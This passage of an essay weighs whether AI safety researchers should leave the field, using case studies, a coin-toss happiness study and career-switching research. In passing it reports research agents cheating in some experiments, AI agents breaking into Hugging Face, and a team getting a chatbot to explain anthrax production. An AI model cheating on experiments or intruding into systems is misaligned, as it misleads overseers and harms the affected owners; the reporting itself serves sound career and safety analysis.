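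Looking for faults that have no benchmark yet should become more valuable for the same reason, since agents can't work on a fault until someone has found and described it. Checking the agents' work should also become more valuable, particularly if Garriga-Alonso is too optimistic about current models. A team that runs 1,601 experiments and expects cheating in 2.4% of them needs a reliable way to find those 39. Even if the agents were perfectly honest, the team would still need someone to notice that the winning method had made the model worse at following instructions.

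These gains may not last, because AI systems are also learning to check research. Chen and colleagues already use one model to review every method and another to look for cheating afterwards. People who move into this work can probably expect a few good years rather than a career, unless hand-off is a long way off. Beginners will also find it harder to learn, because researchers usually learn to judge experiments by running many of them, which agents now do for $4 an hour.

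## Separating impact from personal fit, funding and disillusionment

If an AI agent can now run a researcher's experiments for $4 an hour, the researcher has a good argument for leaving. They may also have just lost a grant, gone two years without a proper holiday, or stopped trusting their employer. Any of these can make the argument look stronger than it is, even to someone who believes they are thinking only about impact.

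Motivated reasoning means accepting weaker evidence for a conclusion one wants than for an unwelcome one. It can easily distort estimates of marginal impact, because these are calculated by multiplying several guesses that nobody can check. A tired researcher who sets each of four guesses 30% too low gets about a quarter of the right answer, since 0.7⁴ is 0.24. A colleague who wants to stay, perhaps because their company shares haven't vested yet, might set each guess 30% too high and get nearly three times the right answer. None of these guesses would look odd on its own, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 12.

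Personal circumstances can still belong in an estimate of marginal impact. A researcher without funding can do research only in the evenings, and an exhausted one gets less done. But these facts concern one person's next year, and a grant or a long rest might change them. They aren't evidence that the field has enough people. A researcher who treats them as such evidence may leave when a rest would have been enough, or may persuade colleagues to leave for reasons that don't apply to them.

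### Richard Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) separates impact from personal reasons unusually well. Möhn left after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, but he told his readers that they should stay.

He began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University in Japan, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He spent much of that year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would persuade a nonprofit called BERI to hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, another research organisation. It didn't hire him, but he improved some of its software anyway.

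Christiano then paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month. This was low for a software developer, and as a freelancer he had to cover his own social insurance and save for months without income. He drew up 23 possible research projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and ran experiments. The results weren't clearly good enough to persuade Christiano to keep funding him. The EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund both rejected his grant applications. AI Safety Camp, a research programme held that year in Toronto, accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself during it.

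None of his reasons for leaving was about what the field needed. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely, but that concerns how organisations recruited, not whether they had enough researchers. His other reasons were about his own position, and most of them could have changed.

| Möhn's reason | What might have changed it |
|---|---|
| No income from research after January 2020 | A grant or a remote job |
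| Few contacts among researchers, who mostly lived far away | Travelling to more events, or moving, which he ruled out for family reasons |
| Gaps in mathematics, machine learning and research practice, with only a bachelor's degree from 2014 | A year or two of study |
| Time lost to "dawdling" | He had this under control by early 2020, too late to help |
| Constant doubt about whether his research was useful | More feedback from other researchers |
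| Four years of doing what he thought he should do | Probably nothing within the field |

Möhn saw that he could earn money part-time, fill the gaps and try again, but he wrote that he didn't feel like it and wanted to do something fun. He enjoyed software development because he could see whether a program worked, whereas research left him unsure. That is a good reason to change jobs, but it concerns personal fit rather than impact.

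His explanation of what went wrong also changed. In March 2020 he thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results before he had learned enough machine learning. By December he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area. He also thought he might have done better in programming language theory, which already interested him, than in the subject that seemed most relevant to alignment. So he may have lacked training, or he may have had enough ability and chosen the wrong part of the field. If someone this candid can't tell which, other people's accounts of why they weren't suited to research deserve some doubt too.

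He planned to work in software and either donate part of his income or save enough to support himself while working directly on reducing existential risks. That autumn he also began coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp, so he was still helping others enter the field.

Someone in Möhn's position has more places to apply today. AISI's grants for outside alignment research, the MATS training programme and Resolution all started after he left. But there are also more applicants, and his strengths might count for less. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software but less about doing research, and AI agents can now do much of the engineering in a research project.

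### Ranking researchers by ability

Möhn reached his own verdict with some help from the grantmakers, but others hear theirs from colleagues. In late 2022, a forum post about ways to buy time before advanced AI suggested that people above a certain level of research ability should stay in alignment and that the rest should do something else. A student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on AI safety objected in *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* that nobody can tell after one year how good a researcher someone will become, because people nearly always have ways to improve that they haven't tried. The student also suspected that people burn out partly because the community keeps hinting that they aren't good enough and never will be. When a reader pointed out that the student's post offered little support for these claims, the student agreed.

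The replies included cases on both sides. At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community told one commenter that he was probably not smart enough for alignment, because he had avoided mathematics at school. The commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged him to continue, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged him admitted being wrong, although the commenter added that he hadn't yet done much impressive research. Another commenter had not met the bar and wished he had given up sooner. He now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and thought blunter advice might have spared him some suffering, though he wasn't sure he would have believed it.

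One defender of ranking compared alignment with medicine, where students must pass several rounds of selection because bad doctors do harm. He argued that bad alignment research can do harm too, and that much of it happens outside institutions that would select people, so researchers should to some extent select themselves. Another commenter thought selection makes sense if an exceptional person is a thousand times as valuable as a good one, but much less sense if the difference is only threefold.

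Suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers will become excellent researchers and produce half of the group's work, as in the Norwegian figures. Suppose also that after a year a mentor recognises 70% of these 20 but mistakes 30% of the others for excellent (both percentages are invented). The mentor then tells 38 people to stay, including 14 of the excellent ones, and 62 to leave, including the other six. Someone told to leave therefore has about a 10% chance of becoming excellent, down from 20%.

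This ranking is useful if there are only 38 jobs, because the chosen 38 would produce 50% of the group's work, while 38 people picked at random would produce 38%. But if there is room for everyone, the field loses half of its output when the other 62 leave, and their work elsewhere has to make up for that. If excellent researchers are a thousand times as valuable as the rest, the chosen 38 produce about 70% of the value, so the ranking helps more when jobs are scarce. However, each mistake also loses more value, since the six excellent researchers whom the mentor misjudged would have produced nearly all of the remaining 30%.

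An employer with few posts has to rank people, but that doesn't mean everyone near the bottom should leave, particularly if they can find their own funding or a supervisor with time to spare. A commenter who had both overestimated and underestimated people recommended short trials of the actual work, since doing a job is the best evidence that someone can do it. He also noted that the same person may seem far less competent in a PhD programme or a depressing job than somewhere else, so a bad year may reflect their environment more than their ability.

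Enthusiasm matters as well as ability. One commenter expected people who were excited about alignment to improve over several years, and worried more about those who did it out of dread and obligation. Another said people get stuck in that state because they believe the world will end unless somebody solves the problem, so any other work feels like a betrayal, but they also believe they aren't good enough to solve it. Someone this unhappy may feel able to stop only if they conclude that their marginal impact is low, and so be tempted to reach that conclusion. They could reasonably stop without it.

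### Two resignations from Anthropic

Distrust of an employer can also look like a judgement about impact. Tech Brew reported that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her objection was narrow, and a job at a company without advertisements would have resolved it. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in February and September of that year, had broader objections.

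Sharma published his letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He had joined Anthropic two years earlier, after his PhD, to contribute to AI safety. He had studied why AI models flatter their users, built and helped deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He wrote that he had "achieved what I wanted to here".

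He objected that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where he said people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name any decision he thought was wrong. He had written more about this in internal documents, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions, and he saw danger in a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one.

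He didn't know what he would do next, but he hoped to take a degree in poetry and do more coaching, group facilitation and community building. According to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic*, he also planned to return to the UK and "become invisible". He seems to have left AI safety research entirely, but he gave no sign in the letter of thinking that another year of it would achieve little. He was proud of the work. He had achieved what he wanted, which may mean that his most valuable contributions were behind him, or only that he was ready for something else.

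Coxon's case is different because he had worked on capabilities research and never on safety. He spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in May because he thought it was more open about safety than OpenAI, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* When he resigned, he wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and gambling with people's lives.

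Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, and he thought exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China were helping to justify the race. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. So Coxon's distrust was partly a prediction that Anthropic wouldn't keep this promise.

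Before leaving, Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety role. He decided against it because even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". This moral reason would apply even if the role had a large marginal impact. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to work for a company that contributes to it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly said that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but was still working there.

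In November Coxon gave the news agency AFP a reason based on impact. He said he would ideally do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time, and that AI had become "a political problem now, not a technical problem". He expected highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. If he is right about that, research that needs five years is nearly worthless, but work on monitoring the next generation of models could be more urgent. Coxon knows a great deal about how fast models improve but has less experience of what safety researchers can achieve in a year.

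He now plans to work for a nonprofit, possibly in AI safety research according to the English version of the interview, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), says he might instead do research on forecasting the future, which fits better with his belief that it is too late for safety research.

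He is unlikely to have left for money, since his Anthropic shares would have vested two months later. He still had OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" at a Stanford event in November, while admitting that he liked money. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. Giving up a fortune is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that his forecast is right.

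The people who stayed had the opposite incentive. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market that month, and most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama. Some of them surely have good reasons to think their work there is valuable, but anyone who would lose millions by concluding otherwise should distrust their own estimate at least as much as someone who has just lost a grant should distrust theirs.

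### Levitt's coin-toss study

Sharma and Coxon reached a decision, but many people spend months or years unable to. The economist Steven Levitt tested whether such people are better off changing or staying (*Heads or Tails*, Levitt 2020). In 2013 he opened a website for anyone struggling with a decision. Visitors chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and reported how happy they were and how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant they should make the change within two months, and tails that they should leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

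In about a year he collected 22,511 usable coin tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job. Many people followed the result. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, heads raised the share who made the change by about 11 percentage points.

After six months, people who had made an important change were about 1 point happier on a ten-point scale than people who hadn't. That doesn't show that the change made them happier, because someone with a good job offer is both more likely to quit and more likely to be happy afterwards. But the coin was random, so Levitt could use it to estimate the effect of the change itself:

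effect = (H₁ − H₀) / (Q₁ − Q₀)

H is average happiness and Q is the share who made the change, with 1 for people who got heads and 0 for people who got tails. For important decisions, the effect was 2.2 points after six months, with a margin of error of about 1.3. After two months it was about 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

For quitting a job, the formula gives 5.2 points after six months, which is hard to believe when the average answer to the important questions was about 7 out of 10. Heads raised the share who quit by only 7 percentage points, so the formula divides a happiness difference of about 0.36 points by 0.07, which multiplies any error in the 0.36 by about 14. The usual margin of error runs from 0.7 to 9.7 points, and even that range is too narrow because the coin's effect on quitting is also uncertain. The study suggests that quitting helped, but the size of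 the benefit remains almost unknown.

Levitt acknowledged that his participants were unusual: they were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were fans of his *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and all were willing to consider settling a major decision with a coin. Only 8,159 completed the six-month survey, partly because the experiment ended before some were due to receive it. He thought these problems mainly exaggerated how readily people follow a coin, and were less likely to distort the effect on happiness.

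*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) reports Levitt's advice to choose change whenever you can't decide. Researchers can only partly rely on this advice. Levitt measured people's own happiness, and someone can be much happier in a new job while doing less good. His six-month follow-up is also short compared with the years a research direction may need. And because the advice favours change in either direction, it gives an undecided software engineer as much reason to join AI safety as it gives an undecided safety researcher to leave.

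Levitt's study is most useful to someone who has compared two jobs and can't tell which would have more impact. They can reasonably let their own happiness decide, and the results suggest that people in that position tend to stay where they are for too long.

### Checking one's own reasons

A researcher who is about to leave because of low impact can ask whether they would stay if somebody guaranteed their salary for the next three years. If they would, funding is a large part of why they are leaving. Möhn would probably have continued for a while, since he was contributing to the Toronto camp until the month he left. But his wish to do something fun suggests that he might not have stayed for all three years.

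The same method works for other motives. If two months of rest would change the decision, the problem is probably fatigue. If the researcher would accept the same work at another organisation, the problem is the employer. Coxon had already tried changing employers, moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he left after four months, by which time he distrusted the whole AI race and not just one company.

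Imagined answers aren't very reliable, however. Among Levitt's participants who said they were certain to make a change, fewer than half of those who got tails had made it two months later. It is better to actually take the leave or apply for the other job before resigning, where that is easy to do.

It also helps to ask whether a colleague with the same skills and a secure post should leave too. If the field has enough people doing this work, the answer should usually be yes. Möhn advised others to stay, which was consistent with his reasons. Someone who would give the same advice but says they are leaving because the work no longer matters should re-examine their reasons.

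The timing of a change in a researcher's impact estimate can reveal a motive that these questions miss. Before applying for a grant, a researcher can write down each guess behind the estimate. A rejection is some evidence about their ability and good evidence about their income, so they should revise those guesses. It is hardly any evidence about what doubling the field would achieve, so if they lower that guess in the same week, disappointment is the likely cause.

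A new job can distort the guesses in the same way. One commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* remarked that beliefs about AI risk influence careers, so it is unsurprising that capabilities researchers tend to think the risk is low and safety researchers tend to think it is high. The job may also influence the belief, so it is safer to write down the estimate before accepting an offer than after.

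People who intend to stay should also check their reasons, by asking whether they would apply for their present job today if they were working elsewhere at the same pay. If they wouldn't, habit may be keeping them there. Someone waiting for shares to vest should ask whether they would still want the job afterwards.

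## Comparing the alternatives and the cost of moving

A researcher with sound reasons for leaving still needs somewhere better to go, and moving takes time that they could have spent working. Let s be the impact of a year in the present job and a the impact of a year in the new one, both net of what someone else would do in the same post. T is the planning horizon, the number of years in which the researcher expects their work still to matter, and L is the number of those years lost to retraining. Moving does more good if

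a(T − L) > sT

or, put another way, if a/s is greater than T/(T − L). The table gives this ratio, which is how many times as valuable the new work must be.

| Planning horizon | 3 months of retraining | 1 year of retraining | 2 years of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.14 | 2 | Never worthwhile |
| 3 years | 1.09 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 years | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 years | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

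Someone who accepts Hazem's guess of 3.6 working years before automation and needs a year to retrain should move only if the new work is at least about 1.4 times as valuable as their current work. When time is short, the best moves usually reuse skills the researcher already has.

Researchers can easily apply the rule unfairly by discounting only the job they want to leave. In the earlier worked example, a successor reduced the loss from a departure to a fifth of the marginal figure. If the new employer could also have hired someone 80% as good, *a* shrinks to a fifth too and the comparison doesn't change. Without that second discount, the alternative looks five times better relative to the current job than it is.

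The two jobs may also have different horizons. Suppose agents will take over a researcher's experiments in two years, but a new job would stay useful for six and needs one year of retraining. The comparison is then between five years of the new work (5a) and two of the old (2s), so the new work breaks even if each year of it is 0.4 times as valuable. A researcher who expects AI to take over only their present task therefore has a good reason to switch, but one who expects it to make all human work obsolete soon has reason to stay close to what they know. Benson-Tilsen's genomics work needs a horizon of decades, whereas Garriga-Alonso's coordination technology probably required little retraining, since he can write software for it with the skills he already had.

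### What changing fields costs scientists

In a study of scientists and inventors published in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further a new piece of work departed from its author's earlier research, the less impact it had. They called this pattern the pivot penalty. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation: people who change research communities leave behind expertise, reputation and contacts.

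It is hard to tell how much of the penalty comes from moving and how much from the kind of person who moves. A scientist who changes topic after running out of ideas may write weak papers, but might have done so without moving. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied moves prompted by outside shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. But scientists could choose whether to take up COVID research, so the kind of person who moved may still explain part of it. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) suggests other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and says the study paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

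Selection into switching may even reverse during a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less often than others in roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more often after that. Some young scientists may switch because they aren't making progress on their first topic, while an established scientist may have students who already know the next one. The penalty for switching therefore probably differs between a safety researcher with four years' experience and one with twenty.

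Xiang and colleagues studied what people lose by changing subject at the very start of a career, using all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large public university between 2013 and 2023. Of the applicants, 38.5% wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The team used the text of about 10 million publication abstracts to measure how far apart the two subjects were. People who made the larger moves had slightly lower undergraduate grades, averaging 3.53 out of 4 compared with 3.61 for those who stayed in their subject, so here too some of the difference between the groups came from who moved rather than from moving.

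After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, the study found that an average-sized move was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, where the overall rate was 15%. A drop of 0.06 in average grade would lower an applicant's chance by about as much. Once enrolled, the movers were slower to finish, with a graduation rate 10.7% lower at any given time. They published about as much as the others and received about as many citations, but were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

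These disadvantages are modest, and they suggest that people lose least by moving before they have built up much expertise. Applicants also did better if one of their references came from someone who published in the new field. Such a reference appeared to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, though on the team's main measure the result could be due to chance. A safety researcher could try something similar by finishing a small joint project with someone in the new field before resigning.

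Joining a team as its outsider may also be better than retraining completely. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* describes why specialists might be expected to do well within one community, where they can produce more and become better known. But papers that combine unusual kinds of knowledge tend to have the highest impact, and a team can combine them while its members keep their specialities. A machine learning researcher who joins a group of biologists keeps most of their expertise and avoids spending years at university to become a biologist.

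All of this evidence concerns admissions, degrees, papers and citations, and none of it measures whether the work did any good. It is most useful as a warning against estimating a switcher's impact from what experienced people in the new field achieve. If a newcomer's work remains 20% less valuable than theirs even after a year of retraining, then over a five-year horizon their annual impact has to be about 1.56 times the switcher's present impact for the move to break even, rather than 1.25 times.

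### Alex Irpan's move into AI safety

Alex Irpan moved in the opposite direction in 2024, joining Google DeepMind's AI safety team after eight years in robotics at Google. A colleague who was staying in robotics had told him that the market rewards specialisation, especially in research, and that robotics was specialised enough to give them an advantage over people with more general machine learning skills. Irpan agreed that this was a reason to stay.

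But his speciality, reinforcement learning, was becoming less useful in robotics. He preferred it because it might produce superhuman abilities, while robotics had mostly turned to copying human demonstrations, which was easier to get working. He also expected software-only AI agents to arrive before capable robots, and he was more interested in how agents make decisions than in their hardware.

Retraining was easy for Irpan because he kept the same employer, had followed AI safety for years, and planned to start with projects that used his experience. He expected other fields to run into problems that robotics researchers already knew well. Since new expertise takes time to build, he thought that if he was going to move, he should do it early, which in the rule means while T is still long.

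He put the chance that AI would wreck everything at around 2%, and thought that was enough to deserve attention. But he hadn't calculated his expected impact and didn't think he needed to, because he found the problem interesting and wanted a change. A safety researcher can use the same reasoning to justify leaving. An expert in testing models for deception would lose an advantage by leaving, but that advantage won't be worth much if agents can soon do the tests.

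### Andrew Critch's move to health technology

Andrew Critch did research at MIRI in 2015 and 2016 and then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He now runs HealthcareAgents, a start-up that patients can hire to collect their medical records, research a question about their health and prepare questions for their doctor. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) presents this work as a way to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

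He gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving. He thinks there is a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, and that everyone dies as a result. He places 28 of those 35 percentage points before 2030.

He gives a further 50% chance to a slower disaster, in which companies gradually automate mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can maintain an economy without people, and humanity then dies from pollution, lack of resources or war. He expects most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. The AI systems might obey their owners throughout, so better alignment wouldn't prevent it. He thinks 1–10% of people would accept the process, and says he has met a surprising number of AI developers who seem comfortable with machines replacing humanity.

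Critch wrote that the first risk was "much more imminent but also much less neglected" than when he began working on it. His estimates also support his choice in a way he doesn't mention. The two risks don't overlap, so among the 65% of futures that escape the first, about 77% end in the second. If researchers solved the control problem completely, and the futures they saved faced the second risk at the same rate, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 15% to only 23%. Removing the second risk would raise it to 65%, a gain about six times as large.

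Critch's plan is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Businesses that depend on living customers have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive, and he hopes they can share in the gains from AI and keep enough power to lobby. A health start-up may still not be a good way to solve the problem he describes.

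He chose healthcare over the other options partly because it does good straight away. It also raises some questions that alignment researchers care about, such as how an AI should look after people while respecting their consent. He also thinks it is a relatively safe subject for international competition. He wouldn't expect Washington to be very alarmed if China's hospitals became much better than America's, whereas either country might see the other's advances in education or entertainment as propaganda.

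In the LessWrong discussion of Critch's post, one reader asked how people could keep this political influence without economic or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that they would have to keep some power over machines to survive at all. Healthcare is one place where people still have that power, as customers. Another reader thought machines would grow so much faster that anything made for humans would soon be a tiny part of the economy. A third suggested that most powerful people would oppose extinction if they saw it coming, so building AI tools that help people agree on what is happening would be more useful.

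A more basic objection is that many companies already work in healthcare. Critch says that business solutions are neglected within effective altruism, but if a strong health industry protects humanity, everybody else working in it contributes to that protection too. To match the marginal safety researcher in the worked example, his company would have to remove only about one part in 40,000 of the 50-point risk. Even that would require the company to grow large enough to affect an enormous industry, the industry to use its influence in the right way, and that influence to affect whether humans keep control of the economy. A later commenter still didn't believe the theory and thought the post hadn't made a full case for it. This criticism is fair, since the evidence for every step is Critch's own judgement.

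One advantage of Critch's plan over most safety research is that better diagnoses help patients even if he is wrong about the economy. He says helping people with their health would be rewarding even if humanity soon destroyed itself. He also thinks he is good at anticipating problems five or more years ahead, and so should work on those.

When he wrote the post, he was still spending 1 to 1.5 days a week on the first risk through writing, advocacy and philanthropy, partly at Berkeley and partly as a volunteer for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. He has mostly left AI safety research if you count the days he spends on it, though he would say that all five days of his working week are about preventing extinction.

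### Four other destinations

Nobody seems to have tracked how former safety researchers fare in different fields, so the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Destination | Skills reused | Evidence of impact | Ease of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Most of them in testing AI models for dangerous knowledge, few in a laboratory | A team can test a defence, but can't count the pandemics it prevents | Easy from work on AI models, hard after years in biology |
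| Information security | Many for people who attack AI systems, few for theorists | A team can test its defences by attacking them, but may never hear of the attacks it deterred | Fairly easy, especially within an AI company |
| Commercial software with donations | Programming, but little research judgement | Strong for some health charities, weak for AI safety | Easy at first, then harder as research skills go out of date |
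| Capabilities research | Nearly all | Progress is easy to measure, but people disagree about whether it does good | Technically easy, though some colleagues may be wary |

Retraining time can vary more within a field than between fields. The AISI team that got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax was already doing a kind of biosecurity, as was Sharma when he built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. A colleague of theirs could move into such work in three months. Over a five-year horizon, it would need to be only 1.05 times as valuable as their current work to justify the move. Someone who wanted to develop vaccines might need three years of training, and the new work would have to be 2.5 times as valuable.

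A researcher's impact in information security depends heavily on the choice of project. Karnofsky argues that protecting one company's models from sabotage achieves more than protecting them from theft. Safety researchers may also have an advantage in security work, because defenders have needed to understand how AI agents behave, as well as how human hackers do, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Returning to safety research may not require much of a move, and Glass.ai counted security staff as safety staff.

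A software engineer who gives away $60,000 a year can save about 15 lives through GiveWell's recommended charities, at $4,000 per life. No other option in the table has such good evidence for its impact. The same money would pay for a year of research by someone like Möhn, at his $5,000 a month.

An engineer who leaves safety research for industry can make up for the departure by donating if the field is short of money, because the donation adds another researcher. If the field is short of capable people, there may be nobody suitable to hire with it. Junior researchers are probably easier to replace, so one who earns well in industry has a better case for leaving to donate than a senior researcher does.

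This plan's weakness is that the donor has to keep giving for years after leaving the colleagues who cared about the cause. Saving some of the money instead, as Möhn considered doing, would make it easier to return, because a researcher with a year's living costs in the bank doesn't have to wait for a grant.

### Is it wrong to take a capabilities job?

Capabilities research needs almost no retraining, so the rule makes it look attractive to anyone with a short horizon. But *a* may be negative, and if it is, the move isn't justified over any horizon.

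Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) that even the companies' safety researchers do harm. Ellen wrote that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them, and that findings about dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas about how to build those abilities. He also argued that managers can move safety staff to other work when competition increases, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. Most of these arguments apply more strongly to someone whose whole job is to make models more capable.

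Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, which listed jobs at these companies, including some unrelated to safety. 80,000 Hours answered that working at an AI company could be the best next step for some of its readers, even in a role outside safety. Its longer guidance argued that a careful, leading company could do a lot of good, and that people learn quickly there and make useful contacts. It suggested that some capabilities work might reduce risk, for example by keeping less careful companies out of the market. It also advised readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

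Ellen replied that many people would apply from the job listing without reading the guidance. He also asked whether OpenAI's quick release of ChatGPT had kept Google from starting new AI projects. It plainly hadn't, which is a good reason to doubt that racing ahead keeps competitors out.

A commenter defended capabilities jobs with the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the work almost as well but might worry less about the danger. The commenter thought a worried engineer might have more influence than the safety team, because the engineer sees more of what the company is developing and colleagues can't dismiss them as someone paid to worry. In the commenter's view, the engineer could also alert the public if the company came close to building something deadly.

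The argument that a worker is replaceable is more convincing for one person than for a hundred. A company can easily replace one engineer, but if a hundred able people take jobs because they think they are replaceable, they may give the company skills it couldn't have found elsewhere. Ellen similarly argued that a whole community would notice if career advisers stopped recommending these jobs, and that any one person's calculation leaves out this effect. He also wanted staff to expose present harms, such as illegally collected training data, without waiting for an emergency.

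Coxon's case offers a little evidence. He took his concerns to his managers, as the commenter hoped such people would, but it was his resignation that made the news. Outsiders would struggle to see quieter influence inside a company, so one case can't rule it out.

Some of the disagreement is about personal responsibility rather than consequences. If ten other people would take a job dumping waste in a river, the person who takes it doesn't make the river any dirtier, but many people would still blame whoever does the dumping. Someone who thinks this way about AI, as Coxon seems to, won't change their mind because a replacement is available.

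For people who judge a capabilities job by its consequences, doubt about whether it helps or harms greatly reduces its expected value. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that their safety work helps and 60% sure that a capabilities job would, and that each would do as much harm if they are wrong as good if they are right. The expected benefit is then 60% of the full effect for the safety work and 20% for the capabilities job, so the capabilities job would need three times as large an effect to match the safety work. An AI safety researcher who expects to have that much influence should be able to name a decision they could change and explain why the company would listen.

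### Leaving in part or for a while

A researcher can also work on safety part-time. One day a week can be worth more than a fifth of a full-time job if the researcher keeps the most valuable tasks, and automation makes this easier. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, choosing what to measure and checking the results took 20 days, and agents could do nearly all the rest. Someone working one day a week would finish those 20 days of work in 20 weeks, about as long as the whole project used to take a full-time researcher. But they may need to spend some of that time keeping up with the field, and it is hard to supervise junior colleagues when away four days out of five.

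A trial is most valuable when the new job could turn out either very well or badly. For example, a researcher with a five-year horizon might need a year to retrain, and think there is a 30% chance that the new work is three times as valuable as their present work and a 70% chance that it is half as valuable. On average the new work is 1.25 times as valuable, so the four years left after retraining are worth five years of the present work, and committing to the move is no better than staying.

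Suppose they can find out which case applies by trying the job for three months. In the good case, the trial counts towards their retraining and the move is worth 12 years of present work. In the bad case, they go back and lose only the three months. On average the trial is worth about 6.9 years, a gain of nearly two years. Even if finding another safety job took six months, the average would be about 6.6 years. No real trial is this informative, but the potential gain is a good reason to ask an employer for three months' unpaid leave before resigning.

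Returning also takes time, and the same rule applies with the jobs reversed. A researcher who leaves with a five-year horizon and considers returning after one year has four years left. If catching up takes six months, safety research must be about 1.14 times as valuable as the new job for returning to be worthwhile. After three years, it must be about 1.33 times as valuable. Staying in touch with former colleagues and occasionally co-writing a paper with them can shorten the catch-up time, and may provide the kind of references that helped the PhD applicants.

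It therefore makes sense to decide in advance what would justify going back, based on the reason for leaving. Somebody who left for lack of money could return when they have funding for a year. Somebody who left because agents had taken over their experiments could return if other teams tried and failed to repeat the agents' results. Somebody who left because the risk seemed low might return if a model deliberately deceived its developers during ordinary use. Irpan, who moved into safety research, wrote that his move might not be permanent and that he would reconsider if progress in AI stalled. A researcher who leaves can ask a former colleague to raise the question every six months, since a person who is happy in a new job may not look for reasons to leave it.

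## How departures affect the research community

Nobody has published an annual exit rate for AI safety research, and counts of the field show only its net growth. The doubling of technical staff between 2022 and 2025 could mean that 300 people joined and nobody left, or that 450 joined and 150 left. Researchers therefore can't tell how unusual it is to leave, or whether their colleagues are leaving faster than before. The closest data to an exit rate come from surveys of people who went through training programmes.

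### Where trained researchers go

In early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, about their current work. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

MATS first published the capabilities figure as 7%. It then excluded two people who hadn't finished the programme within the period and two who had answered late. Including the two late answers would give 4.1%, but other alumni also answered late, so MATS thinks that figure would be misleading.

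The alumni who didn't answer could change the estimate much more. The 72 who answered were 46% of the total, so about 85 didn't. The share still doing alignment research was 78% among those who answered, but the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

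It is hard to tell from some of the answers whether the person has left the field. One alumnus was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and was starting to doubt that their counterfactual impact would be good.

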